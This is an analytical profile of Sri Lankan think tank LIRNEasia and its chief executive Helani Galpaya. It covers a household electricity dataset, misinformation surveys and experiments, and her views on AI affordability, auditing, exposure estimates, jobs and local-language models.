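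### Electricity data from 4,063 homes

LIRNEasia's interest in electricity data also goes back to Galpaya's first months as chief executive. At a public hearing in April 2013, LIRNEasia recommended that Sri Lanka introduce smart meters and vary electricity prices by time of day. Its Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL), which Ariyaratne says was released in 2025, gave researchers some of the information needed to study such a change. A paper describing the dataset followed in September 2026.

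*Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) describes monthly electricity records for 4,063 homes from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Smart meters also recorded electricity use every 15 minutes in 1,438 of these homes. Interviewers asked households about their members, rooms, appliances and habits, and returned twice to ask what had changed. The third round had about 84% as many households as the first. Other public datasets tend to have either detailed meter readings from a few homes or surveys of many homes without them.

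The meter readings have large gaps. Only 20% of the intended 15-minute records exist, and 350 homes lost all their readings to storage failures at the electricity company. The company has few smart meters outside one area. Its Moratuwa branch supplied 1,157 (65%) of the 1,788 smart-metered homes in the first survey. The dataset covers only this company's customers, mostly on the urban west coast, so it cannot represent all of Sri Lanka. It is better suited to comparing homes within that area or testing methods for predicting demand.

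Unlike the phone data, RECON-SL has a clear record of consent. A university ethics committee approved the surveys, and households knew that researchers would link their answers to their electricity use and that they could withdraw at any time. By the time of the paper, people had downloaded the dataset more than 200 times, but its creators knew of no peer-reviewed study that used it. Galpaya is not an author of this paper or of the one on poverty maps.

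### False information online

LIRNEasia's research on online speech grew out of its surveys of internet use. The AfterAccess surveys had covered harassment as well as access, and Facebook's dominance in countries such as Myanmar made platforms' conduct hard to ignore. LIRNEasia then built collections of Sinhala text, including posts from a decade of Sri Lankan Facebook and a set of examples for training software to recognise misinformation. It could not simply reuse software made for English, because Sinhala has far less digital text to learn from.

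By 2024 the team was studying information disorder, the spread of false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. According to a July 2025 LIRNEasia presentation, fact-checkers could not keep up without algorithms, and their corrections usually reached fewer people than the original posts. Many organisations taught people to spot false information, but few knew whether the teaching worked. LIRNEasia, again with IDRC money, ran a national survey and an experiment to find out who was most easily misled and what helped.

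Before the survey, researchers held discussions and interviews with 60 people about how they used and checked the news. Interviewers then visited homes in 150 Grama Niladhari divisions in August and September 2024, shortly before a presidential election. They chose households and adults at random and showed the adults cards with news items to judge as true or false. The timing made the work difficult. According to LIRNEasia's *Human Factors in the Information Disorder and Finding Measures to Counter* (2025), police briefly detained some interviewers, and the team had to replace six of the divisions. The final sample had 2,610 people, of whom 1,797 followed the news in Sinhala and 813 in Tamil.

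According to Daily FT's *66% of Sinhala news consumers encounter false or misleading information* (2025), more than 80% of the Sinhala group shared news and 66% said they had recently come across false or misleading information. Of those who both shared news and had received false information, 56% admitted passing some on. Nearly half of these said they had done so to warn others that it was false, so a count of shared falsehoods would exaggerate how many people believe them.

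The 66% figure depends on people's own judgment of what is false, so it leaves out false stories they believed and may include true stories they distrusted. The test with news cards avoids this problem because the researchers knew which items were true.

The experiment compared five ways of helping people recognise false information. Participants received one of the following:

- a 45-minute class with a trainer
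- a 10-minute video
- a computer game
- membership of a WhatsApp group that shared fact-checks
- time to browse a fact-checking website

A control group read ordinary newspaper articles. Recruiters used quotas, not a random national sample, to select participants aged 18 to 65 from eight districts. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the groups could still be compared fairly. Each person judged 40 news cards before the session, 40 immediately afterwards and 40 at least two weeks later, so the researchers could see whether any improvement lasted.

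LIRNEasia explains in its note on the experiment's method that participants rated each card true, mostly true, mostly false or false, and earned up to three points per card. If each kind of card were equally common, a person who always gave the cautious answer "mostly true" would earn two-thirds of the available points. A lesson that only made people more hesitant could therefore raise their scores without making them better at telling true from false.

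The groups also differed in more than teaching method. Researchers told everyone except the control group about information disorder and said the session would help them spot it, so that warning alone could account for some of the improvement over the control group. The WhatsApp group had an advantage in the final test because its members kept receiving fact-checks until then, while the others had a single session. Four months later, LIRNEasia interviewed strong and weak performers from across the five groups, which suggests that no method worked for everyone.

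LIRNEasia presented findings from both studies in July 2025, first in Jaffna for the Tamil results and then in Colombo. Galpaya opened the Colombo event by explaining the problem, and her colleague Shenali Bamaramannage presented the survey in a talk called "Are we idiots?", according to LIRNEasia's *Day of Information Disorder* (2025). In November LIRNEasia held a workshop to turn the findings into practical measures. Its data team has also tested generative AI tools against misinformation in languages with little digital text and worked on an AI-assisted "ethical spell checker" for Sri Lankan journalists, according to LIRNEasia's *Research Team Archives*.

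### Online work

LIRNEasia had already studied what poorer people gain from a connection. In 2017 it looked at whether they could earn a living from one, studying online freelancers in Sri Lanka and India, who find and deliver paid work over the internet. During the pandemic, LIRNEasia and the Indian institute ICRIER surveyed more than 7,000 people across India about their access to work, education and healthcare, focusing on digital technology. Chandana has also used text-analysis software to compare the skills Sri Lankan employers want with the skills workers have.

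LIRNEasia's work on jobs now includes FutureWORKS Asia, a research network that supported 12 projects in 2026. The network covers a wider range of questions than the freelancer studies and has brought LIRNEasia into the debate about AI and employment. Galpaya has taken a public position in that debate.

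## Public positions on AI

Galpaya has shared her views on AI mostly on conference panels, and LIRNEasia has published short summaries. These paraphrase her far more than they quote her, so they may leave out some of her reasoning.

### Cost and access

In August 2026, Galpaya spoke at a symposium in the Maldives for the national audit offices of small island states. According to LIRNEasia (2026), she warned that AI could open a new divide like the one in internet access, partly because of its price. Data is cheap in many South Asian countries, but for the poorest people it costs more than the international affordability standard of 2% of monthly income. An AI subscription costs about 20 dollars a month, and providers do not adjust the price for local purchasing power.

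At the 2% standard, a person would need an income of 1,000 dollars a month to afford a 20-dollar monthly subscription. Someone earning 200 dollars a month would spend a tenth of their income on it. The standard is for data, not AI, so the comparison only illustrates the scale of the problem. AI companies also offer free versions, so poorer people can still use AI, but without the stronger models and higher usage limits.

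Galpaya also thought that well-designed AI could widen access by letting people who struggle to read ask for information by voice. She wanted governments to price digital services so that most people would choose them, and to spend the savings on the costlier in-person service for those who could not use them. Her plan protects these people only if the savings go to the counters and staff they rely on.

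### Accountability and auditing

At the same symposium, Galpaya described a poor worker who hears that "the machine" has rejected an application for welfare and cannot ask a person to review it. The failure of LIRNEasia's own poverty-mapping model in Sri Lanka's Northern Province supports her concern. An official who knew the area could correct such a mistake if allowed to overrule the model. But a review helps only people who have applied, so if a ministry used a map to decide where to offer support, it would not help families in the places the map missed.

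Galpaya noted that guidelines define "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" in slightly different ways, and suggested asking what they are meant to protect. She proposed the human and socio-economic rights in UN conventions, because these principles have the widest support among governments. She thought researchers had a fairly good understanding of threats to human rights, such as the misuse of personal data, even if they had no perfect solutions. Her examples of socio-economic threats included lenders who turn people away because of their social media activity, taxpayers who pay for huge AI investments and bear the environmental damage, and job losses that outweigh the gains in efficiency.

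This would save governments from negotiating a new list of values. But the conventions bind states, so each country would still need laws to make companies comply. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has never ratified the main UN treaty on economic and social rights. Under that treaty, governments can also fulfil many of the rights gradually, as their resources allow, so people could disagree about how many lost jobs would violate it.

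She advised the auditors to use AI before trying to audit it. She said that audit offices in small island states were not yet equipped to examine other agencies' AI systems, and that few organisations anywhere were. But they could already use AI to look for fraud, she said, because it is good at finding patterns and unusual payments. An office could check every transaction instead of a sample, compare contracts with the original requests for bids, and use images to see whether a contractor had built a road. The experience would teach auditors what skills they needed. They could then work with AI safety institutes on testing kits for developers. The auditors would supply the checks for corruption, and the institutes would supply those for responsible AI.

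This is practical advice for small offices, though it has drawbacks. If an office ran a million payments through a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of them, its staff would have 10,000 false alarms to clear. Learning to spot fraud with AI also teaches auditors little about how to check whether a welfare model treats applicants fairly, which requires access to the model, its data and its past decisions. Ministries may start using such models before anyone can audit them, so the right to a human review matters more in the early years.

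### How researchers calculate AI exposure

Galpaya's most specific criticism is of estimates of AI exposure, which describe how far AI could do or change the work in a job. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, by LIRNEasia's Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), explains that many of these estimates start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 10 to 30 tasks for each of about 900 occupations. Experts, online workers or, increasingly, language models judge how well AI could perform each task. Some studies instead rate the abilities a job requires.

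Researchers combine these ratings into a score for each occupation, often giving important tasks more weight. To apply the scores to another country, they match the American occupations to the categories in that country's employment statistics. The country's average exposure is the sum of *s* × *e* across all occupations, where *s* is an occupation's share of the country's workers and *e* is its exposure score. In the simplest version, only *s* changes from country to country.

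The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) used such scores for South Asia. It classed an occupation as exposed if its score was in the top half of all occupations, and found that 22% of the region's jobs were in this group. It then used a second index to estimate which jobs would still need people, for example because they involve face-to-face contact or responsibility for decisions. About 15% of all jobs, including those of doctors and teachers, were exposed but likely to keep needing people. The other 7%, including call centre jobs, were at greater risk of automation. The equivalent share in other developing economies was 15%.

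Galpaya discussed these estimates in New Delhi on 15 January 2026, at a meeting on AI and labour. According to LIRNEasia (2026), she said that India and Nepal had low exposure because so many people there worked in farming and lower-skilled jobs, while Bhutan and Sri Lanka, with more skilled workforces, had higher exposure. She said that exposure did not necessarily mean job losses, since AI might take over only some of a job's tasks. She also called the predictions "really questionable" because the method assumes that a job in Asia consists of the same tasks as that job in America or other rich countries.

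In an invented example, an American office clerk spends 60% of the week on records and routine letters that AI could handle, while a clerk in a small Sri Lankan firm spends only 25% on them and the rest on paper files, visitors and trips to the bank. If clerks make up 10% of the workforce, they add 6 percentage points to national exposure with the American task mix but only 2.5 with the Sri Lankan one. Using the American score for both countries would hide this difference.

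The World Bank had already acknowledged that its measures came from advanced economies and might not fit developing ones exactly. Hurulle and Ekanayake, whose note came out a month after Galpaya's talk, think the measures are more likely to fit software engineers than farmers, whose work depends on local soil, climate and equipment. They also question the fit for paediatricians, who may have far more patients and fewer resources in a poorer country.

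Other research suggests that Galpaya is right and that the error can be large. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) uses country-specific estimates of what workers do in 108 countries, although for some countries these are statistical predictions rather than survey results. It puts exposure in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) studies the work people could hand over to AI agents. When the researchers replaced O\*NET's tasks with a European list of skills, the slope of a comparison across countries fell from 7.23 to 4.66.

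*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) tested a related problem by asking a language model whether automation was feasible for 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the task-country pairs counted as exposed by the American benchmark but not under local conditions, compared with 6.7% in high-income ones. The study covers automation in general, not only AI. It used American task descriptions everywhere, so it measured the effect of local conditions such as machinery and digital records, not the difference in tasks that Galpaya described. Its local scores predicted companies' use of technology better than fixed scores in 11 of 12 countries, which gives some support for relying on a language model's judgment.

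If American scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries, South Asia's exposure may be even lower than the World Bank estimated, so Galpaya's objection is not a reason to expect more job losses than the World Bank did. However, the scores also come to understate exposure over time, because AI keeps improving after researchers score the tasks. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite a study in which the exposure of a customer service representative's tasks rose from about 50% in late 2022 to about 80% two years later.

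Better data would help, but the alternative sources have gaps too. Skills surveys cover only 53 countries, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), and those for developing countries date from the early 2010s. Ekanayake's *Measuring AI exposure in the labour market* (2026) describes a research group in the Middle East and North Africa that combines expert judgment with job advertisements. But advertisements mostly cover formal office work and miss much of the informal work common in South Asia. Hurulle and Ekanayake recommend that national statistics offices collect details of tasks, starting with small studies of particular industries if a full survey costs too much.

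### Job losses and who gains

Four days after the New Delhi meeting, Galpaya spoke at the annual conference of the Indian Society of Labour Economics (ISLE) in Pune. She argued that AI was taking over hands-on work such as coding and data labelling, while people increasingly set its goals, checked its output and decided its next steps. Some traditional roles might shrink, but others were emerging for people with expertise and good judgment. For this reason, widespread job losses were "not yet fully visible" where companies were using AI, according to LIRNEasia (2026).

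Hiring had already weakened by then. The World Bank studied 28 million job listings from 2020 to 2025, mostly for office jobs in Indian cities, and compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. Monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations most exposed and easiest to automate. The summary for a World Bank panel at the same ISLE conference included this result. It does not contradict Galpaya, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, but it means young people looking for a first job may feel the effects before job losses become visible.

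The new roles she described may not help them much. Entry-level listings grew 21% more slowly in occupations as exposed to AI as software development than in those as exposed as an electrician's work, while listings for senior roles showed no such effect. New skills are in demand, since jobs that require AI skills pay about 28% more. But checking an AI system's work takes experience, and companies are advertising fewer of the junior jobs in which people used to gain it. Galpaya does not seem to regard skilled work as permanently safe, since she had said in New Delhi that even software engineers and model developers might gradually be replaced.

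Her colleague Ali Abboud of the American University of Beirut, who sat on both January panels, is more doubtful that helping workers can be separated from replacing them. At a LIRNEasia session that Ekanayake describes, he called these two sides of the same coin, because a more productive worker leaves less for others to do. Jobs then disappear unless customers want enough extra work to keep everyone busy.

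Galpaya also argued in New Delhi that most of the economic value of AI would go to the multinationals that control the technology, data and platforms. South Asian workers had labelled data for AI systems, and automation was already making many of those low-paid jobs obsolete. She called for more international coordination to make the results fairer. *Digital Transformation, AI, and Platform Work* (Sudusinghe, 2026) reports a similar concern among participants at a session that LIRNEasia held with the International Labour Organization in Bangkok in June 2026. Large companies adopt AI first, so the greatest risk may be growing inequality rather than mass unemployment.

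The evidence on who gains is mixed. The World Bank found that India's technology services exports kept growing quickly while hiring slowed, which suggests that some of the gains are going to exporters based in India. This helps India's trade but does little for the graduates those companies no longer hire.

Before her general call for coordination, Galpaya had proposed a specific measure. At a media conference in Bonn in June 2024, she suggested using taxes on platform companies to pay for fact-checking and digital literacy (LIRNEasia, 2024). LIRNEasia has noted that many poorer countries lack the means to tax technology multinationals, and that it is unclear how much the proposed international agreements would raise. At a press freedom event in May 2025, Galpaya said platforms' control over news distribution had reduced traditional media's revenue.

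### Foreign models and public goods

In the Maldives, Galpaya said that relying on a handful of global AI companies was risky for everyone else, because a political dispute could suddenly cut a country off from a model that essential services depended on. She thought that local models, built for local languages and conditions, might be an important safeguard.

At the launch of a report on India's digital economy in New Delhi on 1 June 2026, Galpaya said it might not be realistic for less wealthy Asian countries to invest in chips and computing power as well as applications, as India was doing. She said many of them would gain most from applications and small models designed for a particular use (LIRNEasia, 2026).

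The sums involved support her argument. Microsoft had pledged 20 billion dollars for India and Google 15 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Chat Intel Tata Electronics CDAC & Asia Group*. Together, these pledges are more than 400 times the budget of the e-Sri Lanka programme, on which Galpaya once worked. They also show that a country can own data centres without being independent, since even India is relying on American companies for much of the money.

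Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper safeguard. A government could keep using a copy on its own computers even if the developer withdrew later versions. It could also train the copy further on Sinhala text, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. It would still need chips, and it would depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Open-weight models therefore give a government less reason to build a complete national model and more reason to collect the local text and speech needed to adapt an existing one.

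At the June launch, Galpaya proposed that emerging economies provide public goods for AI developers, meaning resources that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to keep anyone from using. Her examples were open language resources, a public data repository, and low-cost services for testing models and vouching for their quality. These would lower developers' costs and help consumers trust their products. In the Maldives, she said that governments should supply only the minimum that companies, civil society and other public bodies could build on. In the zero-rating debate she had relied mainly on competition to protect consumers, so her AI proposals give the state a larger role, though still a limited one.

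Language resources fit the definition of a public good best, because any number of developers can use the same collection of text. Testing services fit it less well because, although a published test is a public good, the staff who assess a model can work for only one client at a time and can charge for it. Governments could still justify a subsidy if small companies could not otherwise afford testing. Good tests would also show whether a small local model was better than a large foreign one. The data repository would need strict privacy rules.

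The language proposal dates at least to the Bonn conference, where Galpaya urged researchers to develop basic tools such as translation and summarisation for less widely spoken languages. Another speaker there, Asmelash Teka Hadgu of the language technology company Lesan, warned that when small companies make their technology open, larger ones can absorb the data into their own models, making it hard for the small companies to compete. This is a serious problem for Galpaya's plan, because the multinationals that she expects to take most of the profits could also use anything open to a developer in Colombo. Sinhala speakers might still get better AI from a foreign supplier.

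LIRNEasia has begun to do some of this work. *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that in Colombo on 3 November 2026, Galpaya described the collections of Sinhala and Bengali text LIRNEasia had published and an AI tool it had built for Sri Lankan fact-checkers. Her colleagues presented models for identifying misinformation that was going viral on Twitter. Galpaya had argued in Bonn that platforms, which understood what spread, needed to work with fact-checkers, who understood what was true. On the evening of 3 November, LIRNEasia held a public discussion on local-language AI with speakers from the Indian company Sarvam AI and from AI Singapore, which works on Southeast Asian languages. Sharing costs with other countries would be easier for Tamil AI, which India also needs, than for Sinhala AI, because few people speak Sinhala outside Sri Lanka.

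### AI safety

On 6 November 2025, Galpaya was a panellist at an event on AI safety hosted by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Her panel discussed what AI safety means and how to put it into practice, particularly through AI safety institutes. These are usually state-backed bodies that test models and advise governments on AI risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The event also launched a report on such institutes for poorer countries.

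Galpaya's remarks there are unknown. LIRNEasia's (2025) account of the event gives the panel's subject but none of her remarks, and the host's page, the Centre for Communication Governance's *Operationalising AI Safety*, does not report them either. Her clearest recorded comment on safety institutes came nine months later in the Maldives, when she proposed that they develop testing kits alongside public auditors. She did not say whether small countries should set up their own institutes or share one.

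These accounts record no view from Galpaya on catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing deaths on a huge scale. The largest harms she is on record as raising are mass job losses and the sudden loss of access to essential models. She may not have had occasion to discuss catastrophic risk, since most of these audiences were auditors, labour economists and people working in the media. The only item about her in LIRNEasia's *AI Safety Archives* is the notice of the Delhi panel. The archive also lists an August 2026 television interview with her colleague Merl Chandana about the dangers of AI, including a cyberattack involving an experimental OpenAI model.
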